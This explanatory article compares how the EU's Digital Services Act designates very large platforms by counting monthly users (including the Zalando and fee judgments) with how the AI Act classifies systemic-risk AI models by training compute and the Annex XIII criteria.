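# User reach and model capability as triggers for systemic-risk designation in EU law

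## Two laws that single out systemic risk

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are European Union laws that impose extra duties on a small number of technology companies whose products could harm society on a large scale. Both laws call this danger "systemic risk", but they identify the companies differently. The DSA uses audience size, applying the extra duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The AI Act mainly uses a model's capability, with the amount of computation used to train the model as a proxy. The European Commission (the EU's executive) can also designate a model individually under the AI Act, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of users.

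The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, entered into force on 16 November 2022. It governs intermediary services, which carry, store or help people find information that others supply. These include internet access providers, web hosts, marketplaces, app stores, social networks and search engines, and the law covers any that serve people in the EU, wherever the company has its seat. In its summary of the law, the European Parliament described the guiding principle as treating what is illegal offline as illegal online. Web hosts have a few duties, and online platforms have more. An online platform is a host that also spreads its users' material to the public at their request, according to the Article 3 definitions reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). Very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs) have the most duties. On 6 November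 2026 the European Commission listed 25 such platforms and three such search engines, with reported audiences from 45 million (the pornography site XNXX) to 416.6 million (YouTube).

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, which it sorts by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as grading exams or sorting job applications, to uses with little or no risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. All providers of these models have some basic duties, and providers of models "with systemic risk" have additional ones.

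"High-risk" and "systemic risk" are separate categories that newcomers easily confuse. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, while a model carries systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. A CV-sorting tool can therefore be high-risk even if the model inside it is small and unremarkable, and a systemic-risk model can run inside an app that is not high-risk, such as one that drafts birthday greetings.

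The phrase "systemic risk" also covers different dangers in the two laws. The DSA does not define it, but Article 34 lists the risks a provider has to examine: the spread of illegal content, and harmful effects relating to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, health, minors and gender-based violence. The AI Act defines the term in Article 3(65), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Reach is therefore part of the definition, although the main test is about capability.

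### Service, system and model

"ChatGPT" can refer to three things that EU law treats separately.

The DSA regulates services, and it applies to ChatGPT as the service that the American company OpenAI offers to the public. People type questions into its website or apps, and some of those questions trigger a web search. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had itself reported about 159 million monthly users before the designation, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* by the law firm Burges Salmon.

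The service runs on an AI system, which is software that combines one or more models with an interface, filters and tools. A model is the trained network that turns an input into a response, for instance one version of GPT. The public cannot use it until someone builds a system around it. Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* quotes Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

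The AI Act's scope provision, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists companies that market AI systems separately from companies that market general-purpose models. OpenAI belongs to both groups. A developer cannot avoid the model rules by keeping its model inside its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model generally counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that it offers to others. There is an exception for models that serve purely internal purposes, but not for those with systemic risk.

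A single model can run inside thousands of other companies' products, while ChatGPT has kept its name and its users as it moved through a succession of GPT versions. A regulator therefore cannot treat ChatGPT's user count as the audience of any one model, or estimate that count from the training compute of one GPT version.

### The two triggers and what follows from them

Under Article 33 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a service is in the top layer if it has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU and the Commission has designated it. "Active recipient" is the DSA's term for a user, and it includes people who only see content as well as those who post it or submit a search query.

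A designated provider must assess the systemic risks of its service every year, take measures against them and submit to an independent audit. It must also give researchers access to data, keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows and let users switch off recommendations based on profiling. The Council of the European Union and the European Parliament used the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, to direct providers to examine legal as well as unlawful content that contributes to the risks, and to concentrate on recommender and advertising systems.

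For models, the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. A general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model by either of two routes:

- It has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion elementary calculations.
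- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII.

Most of those criteria cover the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, and benchmark results. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the last two criteria concern users. One is the model's reach in the internal market, where its impact is presumed to be high once it has 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users. Under Recital 111, published on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the criteria should be assessed as a whole.

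All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. These risks differ from those of a social network. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

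### Decisions, presumptions and delegated acts

A platform that crosses the threshold of 45 million users enters the DSA's top tier only after the Commission adopts a designation decision addressed to its provider. The provider then has four months to comply with the extra duties.

Under the AI Act's capability route, a model with high-impact capabilities is a systemic-risk model by operation of law, without a Commission decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody has notified, it may designate that model itself. The Annex XIII route, by contrast, always requires a Commission decision.

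A *legal presumption* treats one fact as proof of another until somebody proves otherwise. For example, EU consumer law presumes that a fault appearing within a year of delivery was there from the start. If a washing machine breaks down after eight months, the buyer does not have to prove that it was faulty on delivery. The shop can rebut the presumption by showing that the machine was sound and that, for instance, the buyer overloaded it. The 10^25 figure shifts the burden of proof in the same way, so the Commission does not have to prove that a model above it has high-impact capabilities.

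Article 52 allows the provider to argue, with its notification, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and if the Commission rejects them, the classification stands. The DSA has no equivalent procedure for a provider to show that its platform is harmless, because it treats 45 million users as a condition for designation and not as a presumption about the individual service's risk. Wikipedia, with 151.1 million monthly users, is designated, as is TikTok.

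A *delegated act* is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under a power written into a law, to supplement or amend non-essential parts of that law without new legislation. The Parliament and the Council can block it. Under the AI Act they have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The DSA requires the Commission to adjust the 45 million user threshold by delegated act if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level. Under the AI Act the Commission can change the compute threshold to keep up with the state of the art, and specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

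| | DSA: very large platforms and search engines | AI Act: capability route | AI Act: Annex XIII route |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is designated or classified | A service | A model | A model |
| Unit counted | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | Training compute in FLOP | Several criteria, including business users and end-users |
| Threshold | 45 million or more | More than 10^25 (presumption) | None overall; 10,000 registered business users for presumed market impact |
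| Who reports | Provider publishes its figure at least every six months | Provider notifies the Commission within two weeks | No notification; Commission acts on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel |
| Room for rebuttal | No procedure for arguing that the service is low-risk | Yes, with the notification | None set out in Article 52 before the decision |
| Way out | One uninterrupted year below the threshold | None set out in Article 52 after a failed rebuttal | Reassessment on new grounds, at the earliest after six months |

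The DSA's rule for ending a designation is in the later paragraphs of Article 33, which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces. A company can also challenge any of these Commission decisions in the EU courts.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

The DSA's upper tier has operated for much longer than its counterpart in the AI Act. Platforms and search engines had to publish their first user numbers by 17 February 2023. The Commission used those figures to designate 17 platforms and two search engines on 25 April 2023, according to its press release *Digital Services Act* (2023). The rest of the DSA began to apply to smaller platforms on 17 February 2024. Since December 2025 the Commission has fined three designated services: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

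The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), its AI Office supported providers, collected information and held technical dialogues about compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a company can have a newer model under the full rules while an older one is still in transition.

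Days before those powers began, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. None of its 43 amending points changes Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII, so the 10^25 presumption, the rebuttal and the user criteria remain as adopted in 2024. The delays that drew most attention, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern high-risk systems.

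Two of the amendments relate indirectly to systemic-risk designation. The rewritten Article 97 restates the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts on the compute threshold and on Annex XIII. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The new Article 75 makes the AI Office the sole supervisor, under the AI Act, of AI systems that are built into a designated platform or search engine or that "constitute" one. For these systems, the office supervises the provider, and supervises a deployer only if it is the same company as the provider or part of the same group.

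## Active recipients: how a platform's users are counted

The DSA's 45 million threshold is measured in *average monthly active recipients*, or AMAR. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 3(p) defines an active recipient of an online platform as any person or company that asks the platform to host information, such as a video or a product listing, or that is exposed to information the platform hosts and displays. Under Article 3(q), an active recipient of a search engine must both submit a query and be exposed to the results.

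The category is very wide because it includes anyone exposed to content on the platform. According to recital 77, viewing or listening is enough, even if the person doesn't click, comment, share or buy anything. Someone who opens a video platform in a browser, without an account, and watches one clip is an active recipient for that month. Registered users who have not opened the app since last year are not counted. On a marketplace, a shopper who reads a seller's listing and leaves counts as much as one who buys. The seller counts too, because it asked the marketplace to host the listing.

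AMAR therefore differs from the figures a company usually has available. A count of accounts includes dormant ones and misses everyone who browses logged out. A count of buyers misses people who browse without buying. A count of visits is far too high, because the DSA counts unique recipients and one person may visit thirty times in a month.

People can also come across a platform's content without using the platform. Under recital 77, someone who sees a link to a video in search results but does not follow it has made only incidental use of the video platform, so the platform does not count them. Website owners are also not active recipients of a search engine merely because it indexes their sites.

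### The six-month average

Article 24(2) requires providers of online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly active recipients (AMAR) at least once every six months, in a public part of the site or app. The figure is the average of the monthly totals for the EU over the past six months. A provider with several services calculates it separately for each.

Because the count is averaged over six months, a single exceptional month changes it little. Suppose a platform has 40 million active recipients in five months and 60 million in the sixth, when it shows a football tournament. Its average is 43.3 million, below the threshold. If the audience stays at 60 million for another month, the average rises to 46.7 million and the platform qualifies for designation.

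Under Article 24(3), the Commission or the national regulator in the provider's home country can ask for an up-to-date figure and an explanation of the calculation without waiting for the next half-yearly notice. According to Recital 78, this is because network effects can make an audience grow very fast, and high turnover or market capitalisation may be a sign that this could happen. A provider gains little by staying silent, since the Commission can designate its service using other information.

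Published notices often contain little detail. Pexels, a stock photo site, stated only that it averaged fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU between January and June 2026. Outsiders cannot tell from such a notice whether a platform has 44 million users or 4 million. The EU's General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, has noted this practice without criticising it. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, in *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*, reads this as establishing that providers need not publish an exact number.

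### Bots, duplicates and accidental visits

Article 33(3) allows the Commission to set a counting method by delegated act. Garot notes in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the Commission issued guidance in January 2023 but had still not adopted such an act for designations. Each provider therefore devises its own method, within limits set by recital 77 and the General Court's judgment of 3 September 2025 in *Zalando v Commission*.

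Under the recital, providers should, where possible, count a person only once, even if that person uses both the website and the app, but the DSA does not require them to track individuals. Someone who watches on a phone and a laptop, logged out on both, looks like two people unless the platform tracks them across devices. Providers may also exclude bots and scrapers from the count if they can do so without further tracking or processing of personal data.

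To exclude accidental visits, many providers count a visitor only after a minimum time on the service. Mason Hayes & Curran report that these minimums range from 3 to 45 seconds, and Zalando had chosen 10. The Court accepted that the right length depends on the service and on how people use it, which leaves providers considerable discretion. On a platform for very short videos, a 45-second minimum would exclude people who had already watched several clips.

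The Court was stricter about visitors who had certainly seen something. The table combines the Court's list of forbidden exclusions with the rules in recital 77.

| The visitor... | Does the provider count this visitor? |
|---|---|
| views hosted content without an account | Yes |
| reads a seller's listing but buys nothing | Yes |
| refuses cookies | Yes |
| uses the mobile app instead of the website | Yes |
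| is in an EU country to which the shop does not deliver | Yes |
| views content, then stays inactive for half an hour | Yes; inactivity alone does not make the visitor a bot |
| uses both a phone and a laptop | Once, if the provider can tell that it is the same person |
| leaves within seconds, before seeing any hosted content | The provider may leave the visit out |
| is a bot or scraper | The provider may leave it out if this takes no extra tracking |
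| sees only a link in a search engine's results | No |
| has an account but does not visit that month | No |

### Zalando's 83 million visitors

The Berlin company Zalando sells clothes and cosmetics online. Some of the stock is its own, sold as Zalando Retail, and the rest belongs to outside sellers in its Partner Programme. In February 2023, Zalando published two user numbers, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *EU retailers get online platforms regulation clarification*. About 83.3 million people a month used the whole site. For the Partner Programme alone, Zalando multiplied that total by the programme's 37 percent share of sales, which gave about 30.8 million.

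The first number is almost twice the threshold and the second is well below it. The Commission used the first and designated Zalando on 25 April 2023. Zalando sued two months later.

The General Court agreed with Zalando on one point, that Zalando Retail is not an online platform. A hosting service stores information provided by others, and the product information on Zalando Retail comes from Zalando itself. Only the Partner Programme qualifies as an online platform. Zalando had argued that the programme also fell outside the definition, because Zalando checks and reworks the sellers' photographs and descriptions before customers see them. The Court rejected that argument because the information still came at least partly from the sellers.

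The count therefore depended on how many people were exposed to the partner sellers' information, which sales measured poorly. A customer who looks at twenty partner dresses and then buys one of Zalando's own shirts has seen twenty partner listings but adds nothing to partner sales. The Court treated merely becoming aware of a product's name, manufacturer, description and photograph as exposure.

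Zalando might still have measured exposure in some other way, but its site's design made this difficult. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, explains that when Zalando and a partner sold the same product, the site had one page for it, with identical text and pictures. Shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size. Because Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen partner information from those who had not, the Court allowed the Commission to treat all of them as exposed.

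Zalando therefore lost on its evidence as well as on the definition. As the law firm A&L Goodbody explains in *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the Court left Zalando free to count only the visitors exposed to partner listings if it could reliably identify them. To get below the threshold, it would have had to show that more than 38.3 million visitors a month, or 46 percent of the total, had seen no partner listing. That seems unlikely on a site that mixes partners' goods with Zalando's own, although nobody established the true number.

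#### Overcounting and undercounting

Under the judgment, a provider may choose any method that is reliable and does not underestimate the audience. A provider that would need more tracking to exclude duplicates, bots or customers of its own shop effectively has to overcount.

The Court saw little harm in overcounting. According to Garot, it reasoned that designation depends on whether a platform reaches a threshold, not on its exact number of users. A platform with 60 million users has the same duties whether its provider reports 60 million or 83 million. An undercount is more serious, because it could leave a very large platform without those duties and so defeat the purpose of the law.

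This reasoning is convincing for platforms far above the threshold but weaker for those near it, where an overcount of a few million can by itself lead to designation. One of Zalando's two estimates was above the threshold and the other below it. In effect, the Court made the provider bear the risk of poor data. This is somewhat reasonable, because the provider designs the site and can best find out what its visitors see.

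Zalando also complained of legal uncertainty because companies had no common counting method. The Court replied that the concept has to fit social networks as well as shops, and that a rule can be lawful even if its interpretation is somewhat uncertain. It held to this despite the missing delegated act and the more detailed guidance for counting "active end users" in the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on the market power of large platforms. Zalando pointed out that other companies counted differently, but in A&L Goodbody's reading, the Court took this as a sign that those companies might be breaking the rules. The Court also rejected Zalando's objection that audience size is the wrong test for risk, and it rejected Amazon's challenge two months later.

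#### The appeal

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. The case number is C-724/25 P. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarises the six grounds. Zalando argues that it is not an online platform, that the General Court misapplied the rules on hosting and that it wrongly presumed users' exposure. It also alleges a reversed burden of proof, a breach of its rights of defence and a lack of legal certainty. The Sunday Guardian quotes the company as calling the ruling an "overly broad and incorrect interpretation" of what third-party content is.

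The grounds of appeal on exposure and burden of proof matter most for how users are counted. If the Court of Justice required the Commission to prove how many visitors had seen partner listings, the Commission would need data that Zalando says even it doesn't have. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, and the designation stands in the meantime.

### The same shop with four different counts

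Many retailers sell their own goods alongside those of outside sellers. In Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025), Annabelle Gawer, a professor of digital economy at the University of Surrey, named Amazon as another example and expected the ruling to have important implications for such firms.

Suppose a furniture shop has 60 million visitors a month in the EU. If it sells only its own furniture, it has no active recipients, because it is not a platform. If it opens a separate section for outside sellers, and reliable records show that 20 million people a month visit that section and that nobody sees its listings elsewhere, it has 20 million active recipients. If it then advertises those listings on its home page, everyone who sees the home page counts as well. If it mixes its own furniture with the outside sellers' in its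 search results and cannot tell who has seen which, the Commission can count all 60 million visitors.

The shop has the same number of visitors in every arrangement, but only the last two arrangements could take it over the threshold. A retailer that wants to avoid designation therefore has a reason to confine outside sellers to one small part of its site and to keep good records of who visits that part.

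When the Commission designated WhatsApp, it relied only on the audience of Channels, a feature that lets organisations and individuals broadcast to the public. That audience averaged 51.7 million a month in the first half of 2025, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. Private messages go to people the sender has chosen, whereas the DSA's definition of a platform requires dissemination to a potentially unlimited number of people. Channels could be counted separately because, unlike Zalando's partner listings, it is a distinct feature with its own audience.

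### The fee judgments of September 2025

The Commission also uses AMAR to set the annual fee that designated providers pay to cover the cost of supervising them. Article 43 of the DSA requires the fee for each service to be proportionate to its AMAR, so the exact number matters for this purpose.

If the fee depended only on user numbers, for example, two services with 100 million and 50 million users would pay two thirds and one third of the total. If both overcount by a fifth, their shares stay the same, but if only the larger one does, its share rises to 71 percent. A provider that includes doubtful visitors, as the *Zalando* judgment requires, can therefore pay part of the bill of a provider that leaves them out.

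When the Commission set the first fees, for 2023, it turned to two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, rather than rely on the providers' own figures, and applied one common method to every designated service. According to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), it did so because providers had used different methods and data sources with different degrees of precision, and some claimed confidentiality. The Commission attached a description of the common method to each fee decision.

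TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, challenged their fees in separate cases (T-58/24 and T-55/24). TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers that providers publish under Article 24(2) and asked for more information where those numbers seemed incomplete.

On 10 September 2025, a week after *Zalando*, the General Court ruled in both cases. It accepted the outside estimates, finding that the fee rules do not rank the three sources of user numbers they list: the provider's published figures, information the regulator requests and any other information available to the Commission. It also accepted the common method as such, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others and the Commission had good reason to doubt that the providers' figures were comparable.

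The Commission lost because it had set out the method in the wrong kind of legal act. Article 43(4) requires it to lay down the detailed methodology for fees in a delegated act. The delegated act it adopted in March 2023 named the three sources of data but did not explain how to calculate AMAR from them. That explanation appeared only in the annexes to the individual fee decisions, which are *implementing acts*, meaning measures that apply existing rules. The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act, and the Parliament and the Council can then object to it. In the Court's view, the Commission had bypassed that scrutiny.

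At the hearing, the Commission argued that a detailed method would need updating from year to year and that the Commission had to protect confidential data. The EU General Court rejected both arguments because the DSA expressly requires a "detailed" methodology and the annexes did not contain the confidential data.

#### Does the Commission now need one method for everything?

The EU General Court held that AMAR must have the same meaning throughout the DSA, for both designation and fees. Garot concludes that the Commission now has to adopt a single method for all purposes. Article 33(3) says the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on counting for designation, and she argues that the Court has in effect turned this into "shall". She credits the legal scholar Martin Husovec with noticing the irony that the Commission's original proposal for the DSA made the act compulsory, while the final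 text made it optional.

The Court formally found only a breach of the rules on fees and of the procedure for delegated acts. It did not say that designations need a delegated act to be valid, and in *Zalando* it had just held that they do not. Mason Hayes & Curran add that the Commission may still use different sources for different purposes, even if the results differ greatly. The Commission would find it hard to ignore a uniform method for fees when making designations, because the Court insisted on one concept, but for now a company cannot escape designation by pointing to the lack of such a method.

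#### The deadline and the appeals

The Court annulled the fee decisions but kept their effects in place for a limited time, so the Commission did not have to repay the money at once. Garot gives the limit as one year from the date of the judgment, which would have been 10 September 2026. However, the operative part of the TikTok judgment requires the Commission to comply within a reasonable period of at most 12 months from the day the judgment becomes *final*.

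The European Commission has appealed against both judgments. A judgment is not final while an appeal is pending, so the 12 months had not begun to run as September 2026 approached. At the end of July 2026, the appeals were still before the Court of Justice and the Commission had not adopted a delegated act setting out the counting method. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, reported in February that the Commission had made this work a lower priority. Meanwhile, TikTok, Meta and Google have gone to court over their fees for 2024.

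### Why the threshold is 45 million

Recital 76 explains the threshold as 10 percent of the EU's population. Under Article 33(2), the Commission adjusts the threshold only when the population has changed by at least 5 percent since 2020 or, after a first adjustment, since the year of the latest one. The new threshold is 10 percent of the current population, rounded to a whole million.

If the EU's population is rounded to 450 million, a 5 percent change is 22.5 million people. The threshold would stay at 45 million until the population changed by that much. It would rise to 47 million if the population reached 472.5 million, and drop to 43 million if the population fell to 427.5 million. Births, deaths and migration rarely change the total that much within a few years, so the most likely cause of an adjustment is a large country joining or leaving the EU.

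The 10 percent is a rough equivalence because active recipients include companies as well as inhabitants, and one person using two devices may be counted twice. If each recipient were a different resident, YouTube's reported audience of 416.6 million would be more than nine tenths of the EU's population, including infants.

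## High-impact capabilities: how training compute stands in for them

The AI Act's capability route depends on whether a model has *high-impact capabilities*, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition, in Article 3(64), compares a model with the best of its time rather than naming a particular skill or score, so a model that had high-impact capabilities in 2023 might be unremarkable if released today. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has no fixed level in mind and expects the required level to change as capabilities grow. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

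The compute presumption stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it, whereas the DSA's threshold changes with the size of the population. As companies train larger models, more models exceed the compute threshold, and a smaller share of those above it are among the most advanced.

Article 51 also allows capabilities to be evaluated directly with "indicators and benchmarks", but the Commission had not specified any when it issued the guidelines in July 2025. In the meantime, the Commission considers a provider obliged to notify only if its model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or if the provider makes a large enough change to another company's systemic-risk model. A model below the threshold may also have high-impact capabilities, but its provider does not have to report it, so in practice notification depends almost entirely on training compute.

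### Why lawmakers chose a figure known before release

Lawmakers wanted providers to assess risks before release, so they needed a measure that is available before a model can be tested. Recital 112 explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing resources in advance, which lets them know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, describes how a developer's estimate of training compute improves as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how many chips it will have, but its plans may still change a great deal. In the last days or weeks, it has settled the design and committed the chips, and its estimate is fairly reliable.

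They give two further reasons for using compute. Outsiders can check it, at least roughly, without seeing a model's secret design. It also tracks training cost, so the duties fall on well-funded companies. They cite one 2024 estimate that training with 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million.

Training compute can stand in for capability only if the two are related. The evidence that they are comes from *scaling laws*, which are statistical patterns in how models improve when trained with more compute. In a data set of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, models trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next piece of text. Compute also helps to predict average performance across many tasks, but it is a poor guide to performance on any single task. This is a weakness if the concern is one specific ability, such as helping someone to make a pathogen.

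The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it must report the estimate to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute use while it develops the model.

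Developers can say little about a model's danger in an early notification, because the model has not been trained yet. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest three notifications: a first when the developer allocates the compute, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final.

### Estimating the compute of a model

A language model consists of *parameters*, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training software then works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

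C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Two models from 2024 show how the formula works. Both are now outdated, but their developers published the necessary figures.

- **Llama 3.1 405B**, from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the threshold.
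- **DeepSeek-V3**, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3 is the larger of the two, with 671 billion total parameters. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token, because the others are not used to process it. Mistakenly putting all 671 billion into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

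The formula is simple but fairly accurate. It leaves out some operations that depend on the length of the training texts. When Erben and colleagues included them for Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate rose from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. In one worked example, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that in training. On those assumptions, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. A cluster of 100,000, the size that Elon Musk's company xAI reached in July 2024, would need less than two and a half days.

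In the 23 cases that Erben and colleagues compared, the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both results and use the geometric mean. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation and lets providers choose any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent.

This margin matters only for models whose compute is near the threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 10.4 × 10^24, and the top of that range is above the threshold. An error of 30 percent would make no difference for a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

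### What counts towards the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of compute used in training, which now has many stages. The European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Compute used for... | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| the main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
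| training other models whose parameters go into this one | Yes |
| generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| training a larger model from which this one is distilled | No |
| training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |
| safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

*Synthetic data* is training material that an AI model produces. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. Erben and colleagues had advised leaving most synthetic data out of the count, because a developer can reuse it for other models and nobody can easily tell which model produced it. But they acknowledged that Recital 111 expressly mentions synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recital.

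The exception for *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, leaves a bigger gap. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the answers of another company's large model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Even if the small model gains much of the large one's ability, the developer does not count the 5 × 10^25 FLOP toward the small model's total. The developer adds only the compute used to generate the answers, and only if the answers are not public. The rule has a practical basis, since one large model's outputs can train dozens of others, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to divide its training compute among them.

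#### Updates and modified models

The training compute counted for a model can keep growing after release, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the 10^25 threshold if its provider uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it over the following year. A new main training run creates a new model with its own total.

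A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough on its own to exceed the threshold for the compute presumption. Very few companies would use that much compute to adapt someone else's model, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

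Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. It is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models, because the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A company that modifies a model with unpublished training compute may therefore become its provider after using much less compute than it would need for an equally large model with published figures.

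If the original was a systemic-risk model and the change passes the one-third test, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. A modified version of a smaller model can also exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because the compute used for the original training and the modification is added together. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 3.5 × 10^24, the second company passes the one-third test and the total is 1.25 × 10^25.

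### How far compute still tracks capability

Erben and colleagues recommend using training compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, a narrower purpose than measuring how capable a model is. This fits the relative definition in Article 3(64) well. The threshold would only have to separate the largest training runs from the rest and rise as those runs grew, without corresponding to any particular ability.

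They also warn that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models can now use more compute when they answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before they reply, which can make a smaller model perform like a larger one. This extra compute is not included in the training total unless the developer also uses it during training. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a threshold for model developers because it is used when people run the model.

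Another reason is that later stages of training now achieve more. For Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that one such stage, in which the model learns from example answers, took only about 1 percent of the compute of the main run. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, the later stages took about 20 percent and improved its reasoning out of proportion to the compute they used. High-quality synthetic data can have a similar effect. In one experiment they describe, it helped a model with 1.3 billion parameters raise its score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent, with about 2 percent more compute. The gain was on a narrow task, and models of that size still lack the flexibility of larger ones, so the experiment does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

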